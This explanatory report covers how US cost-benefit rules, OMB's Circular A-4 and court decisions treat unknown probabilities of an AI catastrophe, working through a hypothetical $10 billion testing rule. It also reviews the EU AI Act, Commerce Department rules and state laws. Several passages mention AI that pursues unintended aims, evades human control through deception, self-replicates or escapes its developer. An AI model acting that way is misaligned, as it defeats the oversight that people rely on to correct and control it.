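# Catastrophe probabilities in the cost-benefit analysis of AI regulation

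## What a cost-benefit analysis of an AI rule needs to know

A cost-benefit analysis compares everything a measure costs with everything it gains, in money where possible. Since 1981, US federal agencies have had to do this for their largest rules, in a document called a regulatory impact analysis. Most of these documents deal with familiar harms, such as car crashes or air pollution, whose yearly deaths analysts can estimate from records. Some proposed rules on artificial intelligence (AI) are instead meant to lower the chance of a catastrophe, an event that kills people on a very large scale. AI has never caused one, and experts disagree about how likely one is. An agency that wants to adopt such a rule has to explain how much the reduction in risk is worth.

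### Who writes the analysis and who reviews it

The agency that proposes a rule also writes its cost-benefit analysis. President Reagan imposed this duty by executive order in 1981, and President Clinton kept it in Executive Order 12866 of 1993, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026). The agency estimates the costs and benefits of its preferred rule and of reasonable alternatives, quantifying them where it can, as described in the Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* (2024). It uses Circular A-4, the US budget office's instructions on regulatory impact analysis. The 2003 version is in force because the budget office withdrew a 2023 revision in February 2025, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*.

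The draft then goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of the US budget office that reviews agencies' major rules. The strictest requirements apply mainly to rules that will affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, the threshold in OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026). OIRA reviews the analysis with the proposed rule and again with the final one.

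An agency does not have to issue a rule because its cost-benefit analysis is favourable, and it can sometimes issue one despite an unfavourable analysis. The Congressional Research Service describes the analysis as one of several inputs, along with the statute and the administration's priorities. Executive Order 12866 gives outsiders no right to sue over a missing analysis, but Arnold & Porter point out that an agency without one still answers to the President and its rule may be delayed.

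The Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) January 2026 rule tightening emission limits for new gas turbines shows what agencies usually have to work with. To estimate how many turbines the rule would affect, EPA (2026) counted 221 comparable units built in the previous five years and assumed that construction would continue at the same average rate. It conceded that demand from data centers might make the recent past a poor guide. EPA also projected the change in emissions in tons, but it declined to put a dollar value on the health benefits, even though there are decades of data on air pollution. It wrote that such values can create a "false sense of precision" (quoted by the law firm Taft in *EPA Tightens NOx Standards for New Stationary Combustion Turbines*). The economist Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method of valuing health risks, told Newsday that abandoning that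 method would undermine the rationale for all health, safety and environmental regulation.

### Why a rule against catastrophe fits badly

*Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on risk analysis for advanced AI, separates two unknowns: how often a harmful event occurs and how large the loss is when it does. Analysts of a car safety rule can estimate both from accident records, but there are no such records for AI catastrophes. According to the paper, researchers have no agreed standards for quantifying catastrophic AI risk, which is as much a problem for a company that regulates itself as for a government.

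The harm that an AI rule prevents counts as a benefit, and any useful AI that it delays or prevents counts as a cost. Some of the costs are easier to estimate than the benefits, because an agency can ask developers what they would spend on staff, computing and security. The analysis may therefore give a dollar figure for the costs and only a few paragraphs of description for the benefits. The law professors Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, whom the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* cites, say that an agency may then adopt a rule for its unquantified benefits without knowing whether they exceed the known costs, or may regulate too little.

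OIRA reviews the rules that agencies propose, but not their decisions to propose nothing. LawAI's *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022) argues that cost-benefit analysis therefore never covers the most consequential decision about many catastrophic risks, "the choice not to act". In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (2022), the legal scholar Alasdair Phillips-Robins reported that no public regulatory analysis had tried to calculate the value of regulating misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend.

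### The formula

In principle the calculation is short:

expected benefit = risk reduction × deaths if the catastrophe happens × value of a statistical life, discounted to the present

The risk reduction is how much the rule lowers the probability of a catastrophe. Multiplying it by the number of deaths the catastrophe would cause gives the expected deaths prevented, which is an average over the possible outcomes. If a rule lowers the chance of an event that would kill 10 million people by 0.05 percentage points, it prevents 0.0005 × 10,000,000 = 5,000 expected deaths. The rule will very probably prevent no deaths, but there is a small chance that it will prevent 10 million.

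The analyst has to choose a number of deaths and state it, since "catastrophe" has no fixed size. Phillips-Robins uses the word only for threats that could kill at least tens of millions, and mentions another scholar who would include a disaster that killed ten million but exclude one that killed ten thousand. A fuller analysis would take several possible death tolls, estimate how much the rule reduces the risk of each, and add up the results. The formula also leaves out injuries, lost property and the collapse of institutions, which an agency could add if it had figures for them.

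### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the dollar value agencies place on preventing one expected death, about $10 million or more in the United States. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation* explains it with a group of 100,000 people. If each would pay $100 to lower their own risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000, the group would pay $10 million in total, and on average one fewer of them would die that year. The $10 million is therefore the sum of many small payments for small reductions in risk, not the amount anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

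Economists infer the payments in two main ways. Wage studies estimate how much more employers pay for jobs with a higher risk of death, after allowing for other differences between jobs. Surveys ask people what they would pay for a given gain in safety. The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) describes the weaknesses of both. Workers may misjudge the risks they run, and they choose jobs for many reasons besides safety. Survey answers are hypothetical, and the sums people name often don't rise in proportion to the size of the risk.

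The Department of Transportation based its value of a statistical life (VSL) on wage studies. It averaged nine of them to get $9.1 million in 2012 dollars, after excluding two others because their estimates, about $22 million and $36 million, were implausibly high. Adjusted for prices and incomes, the figure in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is now $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. EPA uses $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which analysts update to the year of the analysis. That estimate is based on 17 wage studies and five surveys from 1974 to 1991, according to *Revisiting EPA's VSL* (Cropper, Joiner and Krupnick, 2023).

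Some critics reject the wage method. The blog post *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026) argues, following the economist Peter Dorman, that there is no evidence that workers demand higher pay for deadlier jobs. If Dorman is right, the official values lose much of their basis. For an AI rule, though, this problem probably matters less than disagreement about the chance of an AI catastrophe. Estimates of that chance can differ by a factor of a hundred or more, while the official values differ by far less than a factor of ten.

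A value for preventing deaths that is drawn from small risks may not suit a very large disaster. The Department of Transportation assumes that someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk would pay $5,000 to avoid a risk five times as great. It warns that this proportion no longer holds once the payment is a substantial share of the person's income. Whether a rule reaches that limit depends on how much it changes each person's risk, which can be a small amount even when the disaster is enormous. If a rule lowers the chance of an event that would kill everyone in the country by 0.05 percentage points, each resident's risk falls by 5 in 10,000, the same as the larger reduction in the department's example. A rule that removed a 10% chance of the same event would be far outside the range of that example, because each resident would have to pay $1 million at the same rate.

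Even for small changes in risk, the usual value is probably incomplete. Wage studies are based on people who accept a danger to themselves, so they don't measure what those people would pay to prevent the deaths of everyone they know. EPA notes that in many studies people offer to pay more for a measure that also protects others. The formula also omits the loss of humanity's future. Phillips-Robins reports that some researchers think this loss would make human extinction far worse than a disaster that killed most people.

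### Discounting

Analysts give less weight to benefits and costs that come later. They divide each amount by one plus the discount rate, once for each year of delay. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* gives an example with a 7% rate, in which a $200 million cost counts as $187 million if it begins a year later and $175 million if it begins two years later.

Over long periods, the choice of discount rate can determine the result. A dollar of benefit fifty years away is worth about 3 cents today at 7%, and about 37 cents at 2%, the rate associated with the withdrawn 2023 revision of Circular A-4. According to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, the lower rate makes analyses much more favourable to policies that protect future generations.

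The discount rate has a modest effect over a decade. If a rule prevents 500 expected deaths in each of the next ten years, and each is valued at $10 million, the benefit is $5 billion a year, or $50 billion in all. Discounting reduces this to about $35 billion at 7% and about $45 billion at 2%. An agency worried about an AI catastrophe in the next few years would therefore get similar estimates with either rate.

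### Baseline probability and risk reduction

The baseline probability is the chance of catastrophe over a stated period if the government does not adopt the rule. Public argument about AI is mostly about whether this chance is 10%, 1% or close to nothing. The formula uses the risk reduction, which is the baseline probability minus the probability with the rule in place. The table shows how much the two can differ. It assumes a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people, a period of ten years and a value of $10 million per statistical life.

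| Baseline probability | Probability with the rule | Risk reduction | Expected deaths prevented | Benefit before discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | none | 0 | $0 |
| 10% | 9.9% | 0.1 percentage points | 10,000 | $100 billion |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.05 percentage points | 5,000 | $50 billion |

The benefit of a rule depends on how much it reduces the probability of catastrophe. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a rule that halves a one-in-a-thousand chance of it is worth $50 billion, while a rule that has no effect on a 10% chance is worth nothing. An agency that accepts a baseline of 10% therefore still needs to know how much a particular rule would lower it before deciding whether the rule is worth adopting.

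The baseline still matters for two reasons. First, it limits the possible benefit, because a rule cannot remove more risk than exists. Second, people often describe a rule's effect as a fraction of the risk, such as a half or a tenth. The analyst must multiply that fraction by the baseline to get percentage points, so a dispute about the baseline also affects the estimated benefit. If engineers could show directly that a safeguard removes 0.05 percentage points of risk, the agency would not need to know whether the baseline was 0.1% or 10%.

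Estimating how much a rule would reduce risk takes different evidence from estimating the baseline. Analysts need to know whether tests find dangerous abilities, whether companies act on the findings, and whether dangerous work moves to developers outside the rule's reach. If the work moves, the rule could even raise the risk, which would make its expected benefit negative. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) address risk reduction in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*. They judge some categories of measure more promising than others, and advise decision-makers to consider those that need no federal involvement.

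### An example: a $10 billion rule

The example from here on is a hypothetical US agency rule that requires the leading AI developers to test their most capable systems for dangerous abilities and to secure them against theft and tampering. Testing and security cost $10 billion over ten years, after discounting to present value. Spread evenly at a 7% rate, that is about $1.4 billion a year, well above the $100 million threshold, so the agency would have to give OIRA a full analysis. The $10 billion excludes any loss from delaying useful AI.

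The example counts only deaths in the United States and assumes a population of 330 million, which is therefore the largest possible death toll. It values a statistical life at $10 million, a round number below the Department of Transportation's current figure. The agency then has a cost, a population and a value per life, but it still needs to know how much the rule reduces the risk.

Scholars disagree about how a cost-benefit analysis should treat the risk of catastrophe. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes John McGinnis, who weighs the benefits of continued AI progress and finds "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risks at present. Cass Sunstein, a former head of OIRA, accepts a large margin of safety where a catastrophe is possible and nobody can determine its likelihood, provided regulators choose the least costly means. The economists John Kay and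 Mervyn King think probabilities for such events are misleading and that people can talk about the events "only in terms of stories". Phillips-Robins answers that officials have to choose among policies, and that any choice implies some view of the odds. He wants agencies to give numbers along with a reasoned argument in words.

Can an agency justify the $10 billion without an explicit probability? If not, could it use an official figure from a government body or a scientific panel set up by governments?

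## What US guidance and the courts require when a probability is unknown

No general US law requires an agency to state the probability of a catastrophe before it regulates to prevent one. Congress can require a number in a particular statute but seldom does. Most of the pressure to give one comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which includes OIRA. OMB expects a formal analysis of uncertainty, with explicit probabilities, for the most expensive rules, but agencies often do not provide those probabilities.

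The hypothetical AI testing rule would cost about $1.4 billion a year, so it would be subject to OMB's strictest instructions, which apply to the largest rules, starting at $1 billion.

Those instructions rest on Executive Order 12866. Under the order, as quoted in OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023), agencies measure benefits "to the fullest extent that these can be usefully estimated" and describe in words the important ones they cannot quantify. They may adopt a rule only after a reasoned determination that its benefits justify its costs. President Reagan's 1981 order had required benefits to outweigh costs. The word "justify" leaves more room for a benefit without a dollar figure, such as a lower chance of catastrophe.

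### What OMB demands and what it only advises

The 2003 Circular A-4 consists mostly of advice, but OMB made a few things compulsory. The table sets it beside the withdrawn 2023 version.

| Subject | 2003 version (in force) | 2023 version (withdrawn) |
|---|---|---|
| Formal analysis of uncertainty for rules with effects of $1 billion or more a year | Agencies must provide it | Agencies should provide it "when feasible and appropriate" |
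| Expected values, where an agency can estimate a probability distribution | Agencies must give them | Agencies should give a mean or median |
| Break-even analysis, where unquantified benefits are likely to be important | Agencies should carry it out | Agencies may consider it |
| Asking experts for probabilities | OMB suggests it | OMB suggests it |
| Scenarios without probabilities, where the science is too uncertain | Agencies may use them | Agencies may use them |

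A probability distribution lists the possible outcomes and the chance of each. The expected value is the average of those outcomes, weighted by their chances. In the 2003 text, OMB tells agencies to generally assume that society is risk neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average loss and not about how widely losses vary. An agency that assumes otherwise must give its reasons. OMB also considers worst-case estimates inadequate in most analyses because they leave out how likely the worst case is, so describing an AI system that kills everyone would not be enough to satisfy OIRA.

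Where data are missing, OMB suggests expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for probabilities. The analyst then combines the answers, usually by computer simulation. In a very small hypothetical version for the AI rule, three experts put the baseline probability at 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. Three others think the rule would remove none, a tenth or half of the risk. The analyst gives every answer equal weight, treats the two sets as independent, and values a catastrophe with 10 million deaths at $100 trillion.

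The nine combinations give a mean benefit of about $74 billion, before discounting, and a median of $5 billion. The rule costs $10 billion, so it passes a cost-benefit test if the agency uses the mean but not if it uses the median. The answer from the one expert who chose 1% accounts for 90% of the mean. If the agency reported the whole distribution, readers could see how much depends on that answer, which a single "best estimate" of $74 billion would hide.

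When scientific uncertainty is too great to estimate probabilities, OMB allows an agency to present several plausible scenarios without saying how likely each is, along with any evidence that bears on their likelihood. The agency should also consider doing more research before making the rule, and may consider postponement as an alternative if it counts the cost of waiting. If it cannot quantify an important benefit, it should do a break-even analysis, which finds how large the benefit would have to be for the rule to be worth its cost.

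OMB never explained how its permission to use scenarios fits with the formal analysis it requires above $1 billion. Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) calls the 2003 guidance vague on catastrophic outcomes whose probability nobody can quantify with reasonable confidence, and suggests it may already have been behind the state of the art when OMB issued it. The AI agency would probably be prudent to attempt the formal analysis, explain which inputs it could not estimate, and use scenarios for those.

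OMB enforces its guidance by holding up rules. In a 2004 memo, it warned agencies that it might return a rule because of its regulatory analysis. Practice is looser than the guidance. Robinson (2025) points out in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that the analyses of many major rules lack reasonably complete estimates of benefits and costs, and that some don't quantify benefits at all. Robinson, who has worked on policy analyses for over 40 years, finds it unclear how much of this is due to a shortage of data or time and how much to reluctance to undermine a policy the administration wants. An AI rule without a probability would therefore not be unusual, but it would still need the administration's support, because OIRA answers to the President.

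### The 2023 passage on catastrophic events

OMB came closest to addressing the AI rule's problem in the 2023 Circular's passage on break-even analysis. There it described an agency that can estimate a catastrophe's effects but has difficulty assessing how much a rule would change the catastrophe's probability. OMB said such an agency could show how much the rule would have to reduce the probability to yield positive net benefits, but should not suggest that the sign of the net benefits is certain when it isn't.

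OMB proposed a grid for rules with two unknowns, marking which combinations of values would make the benefits cover the cost. Its example was a pollution rule for which both the effectiveness and the value of each avoided sick day were uncertain. An agency regulating AI could put the baseline probability of catastrophe on one axis and the fraction of that risk the rule would remove on the other.

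OMB made other changes that would have mattered for catastrophes. It told agencies not to leave out an effect merely because the estimate is highly uncertain, though it asked for particular care with speculative effects. It also told them to allow for risk aversion where practicable. People pay more for fire insurance than they lose to fire on average, and they may likewise value protection from a catastrophe more than the expected number of deaths prevented would imply. OMB conceded that it is hard to find out what people would pay to avoid an unprecedented risk.

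President Trump ordered this version revoked on January 31, 2025, and OMB complied in February. It had applied to proposed rules for less than a year, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*. OMB has not issued a new version since. Cordes (2026), one of the eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, still argues for one, with caveats, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*.

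The withdrawal matters less for an AI rule than it may seem. The 2003 text has no comparable passage on catastrophic events, but its general instruction on break-even analysis covers them and is more firmly worded. The agency has lost a convenient precedent for its method and the escape clause "when feasible and appropriate", so for a rule above $1 billion a year it must now meet a stricter requirement to quantify than in 2024.

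### Executive Order 14192 and the weight of costs

The order that revived the 2003 Circular, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), also limits regulatory costs. An agency that proposes a new regulation must identify at least ten existing ones to repeal, and must offset the new costs by eliminating existing costs. For fiscal year 2025, the combined cost of new and repealed regulations had to be significantly below zero. For each later year, OMB's director sets the total cost that an agency may add or must remove.

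All of these limits apply only to what rules cost, so benefits do not count towards them. If the AI agency persuaded OIRA that its $10 billion rule was worth $50 billion, it would still have to find offsetting savings and fit the rule within its allowance. A better estimate of the probability would not change this. Executive Order 12866 continues to apply, so the agency would have to meet both orders.

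The order's limits do not apply where a statute requires the rule, and the director can exempt particular regulations. The order also excludes regulations issued with respect to a national security or homeland security function. The part of the AI rule that protects systems from theft might qualify for this exclusion, especially if foreign governments were the likely thieves. A general duty to test for dangerous abilities is less likely to qualify.

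### Proposals to put catastrophe into the guidance

In 2022, Phillips-Robins, who wants agencies to put numbers on catastrophic risks, proposed that the federal guidance address them explicitly. In 2023, the year of OMB's revision, Winter, Van Arsdale and Frazier also urged that the guidance cover catastrophic risk. OMB's passage on catastrophic events partly met these proposals by offering agencies a technique, but it left them free to ignore catastrophes altogether.

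Legal Planet describes a different model, borrowed from a regulation on environmental impact statements, which are agencies' studies of how their projects would affect the environment. The regulation required an agency that lacked essential information to say what was missing and summarize the credible evidence. The agency also had to consider catastrophic consequences, even if their probability was low, as long as the analysis was supported by credible scientific evidence and not based on pure conjecture. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality withdrew the regulation in 2025.

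The environmental model is easier to apply to AI, because an agency can summarize evidence about dangerous abilities without agreeing on a probability. But the agency cannot tell from that summary whether $10 billion is too much to pay. Phillips-Robins's approach allows that judgment, but it requires numbers that many experts would dispute.

### How the courts treat a risk without a number

Outsiders cannot sue to enforce Executive Order 12866 or the Circular, but they can challenge a final rule under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires judges to set aside "arbitrary" decisions. Judges ask whether the agency considered the relevant factors and gave an explanation that fits the evidence. They also ask what the statute behind the rule requires, and the answer often decides the case.

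The statute in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) required EPA to regulate hazardous emissions from power plants if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary". EPA made that finding without considering cost. The rule would cost $9.6 billion a year, while the quantifiable benefits from reducing the hazardous pollutants themselves were $4 million to $6 million. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that EPA acted unreasonably by treating cost as irrelevant. But it expressly declined to require a formal analysis that assigns a monetary value to every advantage and disadvantage, and it let the agency decide how to account for cost. Under a similarly worded AI statute, the agency would have to consider the AI rule's $10 billion cost and explain why the rule was worth it, but it could do so without stating a probability.

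Some statutes require more. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), for example, must consider how its rules affect efficiency, competition and the raising of capital. In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., struck down a rule that would have let large, long-standing shareholders put their own board candidates on a company's ballot. The judges faulted the SEC for failing to quantify some costs or explain why it could not, relying on weak evidence of benefits, and leaving serious objections unanswered.

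The same court was more forgiving in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2014), which concerned a rule requiring companies to disclose whether their products contained minerals that might finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The SEC could not estimate how much violence disclosure would prevent, but the court held that an agency need not "measure the immeasurable". It mattered that Congress had ordered the rule and had already judged that disclosure would do some good. The court did strike down part of the rule on free speech grounds.

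An AI agency that acted on a direct order from Congress could rely heavily on the 2014 decision. If it acted on its own initiative, under a statute like the SEC's, its position would be more like the SEC's in 2011. It would have to explain why it gave no probability and respond to any estimate that a company or researcher submitted during the public comment period.

The most direct ruling on unquantifiable probabilities is *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) refused to consider a terrorist attack in its environmental review of a plan to store spent nuclear fuel at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, partly because nobody could determine the probability of one. The federal appeals court for the western states rejected this reason. It held that the NRC could examine likely methods of attack, the site's weaknesses and the possible damage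 without a numerical probability, and noted that the NRC's own rules called for describing in words what it could not quantify.

By analogy, an agency could not dismiss an AI catastrophe merely because it had no figure for its probability. It could study how someone might steal a system, which safeguards might fail and how many people might die as a result. The analogy is limited because the case concerned a duty to study environmental effects, and an agency that meets this duty can still approve the project. In 2009 another appeals court, in Philadelphia, refused to require a similar study, reasoning that the NRC's licensing decision was too remote a cause of a terrorist attack. In a 2025 case about a railway in Utah, the Supreme Court told judges to give agencies substantial deference over the scope of environmental reviews.

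*Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983) shows how far courts may defer when an agency does adopt a number. The NRC had told its licensing boards to assume that certain nuclear waste, once permanently buried, would release no radioactivity into the environment. Nobody could be sure of that, and a lower court found the assumption arbitrary. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld it because the NRC had examined and disclosed the uncertainties, used the assumption for a limited purpose, and made cautious assumptions elsewhere that offset it. The justices wrote that a court reviewing predictions at the frontiers of science must generally be "at its most deferential".

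An AI agency could cite this case to defend an estimate of 0.1%, if it explained the estimate and disclosed the doubts about it. An agency that assumed a probability of zero could cite it too. But the court deferred to the NRC partly because of its long experience with nuclear waste, and no agency has comparable experience with AI catastrophes. This deference also doesn't extend to what a statute means, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges must decide that for themselves.

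Two older decisions are less favorable to a rule whose benefits are all unquantified. In one, *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), an appeals court threw out EPA's ban on most asbestos products. The statute then required EPA to choose the least burdensome adequate measure, and the judges thought that EPA had used unquantified benefits to justify enormous costs. They wrote that such benefits can "tip the balance in close cases" but cannot shift it wholesale. Congress dropped the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016. But a court that took the same view of an AI statute would probably reject a $10 billion rule backed only by a description of possible harms.

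In the *Benzene* case (1980), the Supreme Court came closer to requiring a minimum probability. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had tightened the workplace limit on benzene, which causes cancer. Four of the five justices who voted to strike down the new limit read the statute as requiring a finding that the existing risk was "significant". They suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death plainly would not count and that a one-in-a-thousand chance might. They added that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket" and that the agency did not need scientific certainty. If Congress used similar words about AI, the regulating agency would have to show that the baseline probability was above some modest level, but not exactly what it was.

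An agency that publishes a number also takes a legal risk. In *National Association of Home Builders v. EPA* (2012), the appeals court in Washington upheld EPA's rule on lead paint but warned that a serious flaw in a cost-benefit analysis can make a rule unreasonable if the agency relied on the analysis. Leiserson (2026), in *Reforming regulation*, raises a similar concern that the cost-benefit analyses OMB demands for rules on taxes and benefit payments can give opponents grounds for a legal challenge. An agency regulating AI would invite such a challenge if it presented 0.1% as an established fact. It would be safer for the agency to present the figure as one expert's estimate, show the results with other estimates, and explain why it would adopt the rule anyway.

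## How analyses of actual AI rules have treated catastrophe

Governments that analyzed AI rules have usually estimated the cost of compliance and described the benefits in words. No known official analysis of an AI rule gives a probability of catastrophe, and few were required to give one. Legislatures can pass a statute without weighing its costs against its benefits. In the United States, the main federal AI rules so far have come from the Commerce Department, whose powers over defense and exports free it from some of the usual procedures.

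### The European Union's AI Act

Under its guidelines, the European Commission prepares an impact assessment for any proposal likely to have significant economic, environmental or social effects. Its internal Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviews the draft, much as OIRA reviews US analyses. The board rejected the first draft for the AI Act and accepted a revised one in March 2021.

The Commission was most precise about companies' costs. The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. For an average high-risk system, priced at about €170,000, the Commission estimated that the supplier would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification, and that an organization using the system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. It described the benefits, including safer products, better protection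 of fundamental rights and greater trust in AI, but gave no comparable figure for them and no probability of a large-scale disaster.

The 2021 proposal was mostly about particular uses of AI rather than catastrophe. The European Parliament and the member governments later added duties for developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The preamble to the final 2024 Act lists examples of these risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons and loss of control over models that do not follow human intent. The Commission's assessment predates these duties, so the part of the Act that most resembles the hypothetical US testing rule became law without a full impact assessment.

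The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, and it requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess that risk. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's 2025 code of practice, which lets them express the result in numbers or in words. Regulators could eventually collect probabilities this way, but the figures would come from companies with an interest in keeping them low.

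The 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months, to December 2027, for most systems and by 12 months, to August 2028, for AI in products that already need safety approval. The Commission considered the changes targeted and said they did not need a full impact assessment, so it published a shorter staff document that dealt mainly with companies' savings. A full analysis would have compared those savings with the harm that the duties would have prevented during the delay. The delay has little bearing on catastrophe, though, because the amendment did not postpone the duties for models with systemic risk, which had applied since August 2025.

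### The Commerce Department's reporting proposal

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that developers of the most advanced models report to it every quarter (Federal Register, 2024). The requirement would apply to anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations or acquired a very large computing cluster. Developers would have to describe their training plans, security measures and safety test results.

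The proposal counted as "significant" under Executive Order 12866, so it was subject to OIRA review, but Commerce published little analysis with it. Commerce estimated that companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on paperwork, and that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds at the time. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each. At an assumed $200 an hour, the total cost is $1 million a year, or 1% of the amount that triggers a full analysis. The cost is low because companies would have to report their tests but not run new ones.

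Commerce described the benefits as information for national defense. Officials would learn whether models were reliable enough for military equipment, how well developers protected them from cyberattack, and whether they could help non-experts make biological weapons. Commerce also asked for the results of tests for self-replication, and its definition of the models at issue included those that could evade human control through deception. It put no monetary value on this information and gave no probability of harm.

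A reporting rule is harder to value than a testing rule because a report does not prevent anything by itself. An analyst would have to estimate how often a report would reveal a danger that the developer was not already handling, how often the government would act on it in time, and how much that action would lower the risk. President Trump repealed the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025 (DLA Piper, *Commerce Department unveils new rules on responsible diffusion of artificial intelligence technology*, 2025).

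### The Commerce Department's export rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued a much broader rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It required licenses to export advanced AI chips and the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of the most advanced closed models. Officials warned that AI could make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction and could support powerful cyberattacks. They also expected AI to improve access to healthcare, education and food if trustworthy users ran it securely. They described both the dangers and the benefits as possible but gave no probabilities.

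Agencies often publish a long regulatory impact analysis as a separate document. The official record of the export rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) lists no supporting documents, so any published estimate of its costs would have to be in the rule itself.

Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce its 2025 export rule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the export rule was still legally in effect, and that the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress. Commerce had made the change in a press release, which does not need a regulatory impact analysis. An agency can therefore suspend an AI rule in practice without estimating how much risk returns. LawAI identified a similar gap in decisions not to regulate.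 In February 2026 Commerce sent OIRA a final rule to replace the 2025 one, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026).

Commerce had already relaxed one export control in January 2026, when it began deciding case by case whether to license sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, instead of presuming it would refuse. In the Federal Register (2026), it estimated that the change would bring 100 more license applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork. It did not estimate the value of the chips sold or the effect on China's AI capabilities, either of which would matter far more than the paperwork.

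An agency can do a fuller analysis even when a rule's purpose is national security. GAO reported that the same bureau prepared a cost-benefit analysis for its rule on foreign technology in internet-connected vehicles. That was a major rule, which generally means one with an economic effect of at least $100 million a year.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. It defines a catastrophic risk as one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through routes such as help with weapons or a model's escape from its developer's control. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or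 serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Both thresholds are far below the tens of millions of deaths that Phillips-Robins has in mind.

SB 53 covers risks that are "foreseeable and material" but sets no numerical threshold for likelihood, so a developer or a court has to decide what those words mean.

Neither California nor New York has to do a cost-benefit analysis before passing a law. California's appropriations committees estimate what a bill will cost the state, including the staff needed to receive incident reports. In New York, the bill's sponsor attaches a memorandum with a section on fiscal effects. Because these documents are for the state budget, they do not have to compare developers' costs with the deaths a law might prevent, and so do not require a probability of catastrophe.

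State agencies face stricter requirements for economic analysis than state legislatures do. In California, an agency must prepare a detailed assessment of the costs and benefits of any regulation it proposes that would have an economic impact above $50 million in a year. New York agencies generally have to publish a regulatory impact statement with their rules. Either state could therefore analyze an AI safety rule more thoroughly than the statute that authorizes it.

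### Which AI measures need a cost-benefit analysis

| Measure | Is a cost-benefit analysis required? |
|---|---|
| Act of Congress | No. The Congressional Budget Office estimates its effect on the federal budget |
| State statute, such as SB 53 or the RAISE Act | No |
| Federal rule with effects of $100 million or more a year | Yes, a full one, which OIRA reviews |
| Smaller "significant" federal rule, such as the 2024 reporting proposal | A shorter assessment of costs and benefits for OIRA |
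| Export rule on non-defense goods, such as AI chips | The same as for other federal rules, but without the duty to invite public comment |
| Voluntary standard or agreement with developers | No |
| EU law that the Commission proposes | Usually an impact assessment, which may not cover later amendments |

Executive Order 12866 excludes rules on military and foreign affairs, but not rules on exporting non-defense goods, so AI chip rules are subject to OIRA review. Their main exemption comes from the 2018 export control statute, which lets Commerce issue them without first inviting comments. It also removes them from ordinary judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a company that thought Commerce had ignored a credible estimate of the risk could not bring the usual claim that the rule was arbitrary.

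Commerce also exempted its January 2026 chip rule from the limits on regulatory costs in Executive Order 14192, because it considered national security the rule's main direct benefit. An agency that used this exemption for the protections against theft in the hypothetical testing rule would still have to submit a full analysis to OIRA.

### What would bring an AI rule before OIRA

A new federal statute would bring OIRA into AI safety if it required an agency to write the detailed rules. According to Phillips-Robins, about a third of agency regulations come from explicit requirements in statutes. A statute that required developers to test their systems for dangerous abilities, and left the details to an agency, would produce something close to the hypothetical rule. If the rule cost $100 million or more a year, the agency would have to do a full analysis, even if Congress had required it to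 regulate. Congress could instead write the duties into the statute itself, as California did, and no federal body would then have to compare the costs with the benefits.

Giving the job to an independent commission, such as the Federal Trade Commission, would probably not avoid the requirement. In February 2025, President Trump extended OIRA's review to these commissions, which had long been exempt.

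Trump wants a federal law that would limit state regulation. In a December 2025 executive order in the Federal Register (2025), he called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of 50 different state regimes. Congress could override state rules and create few federal ones, which would leave agencies with little to analyze.

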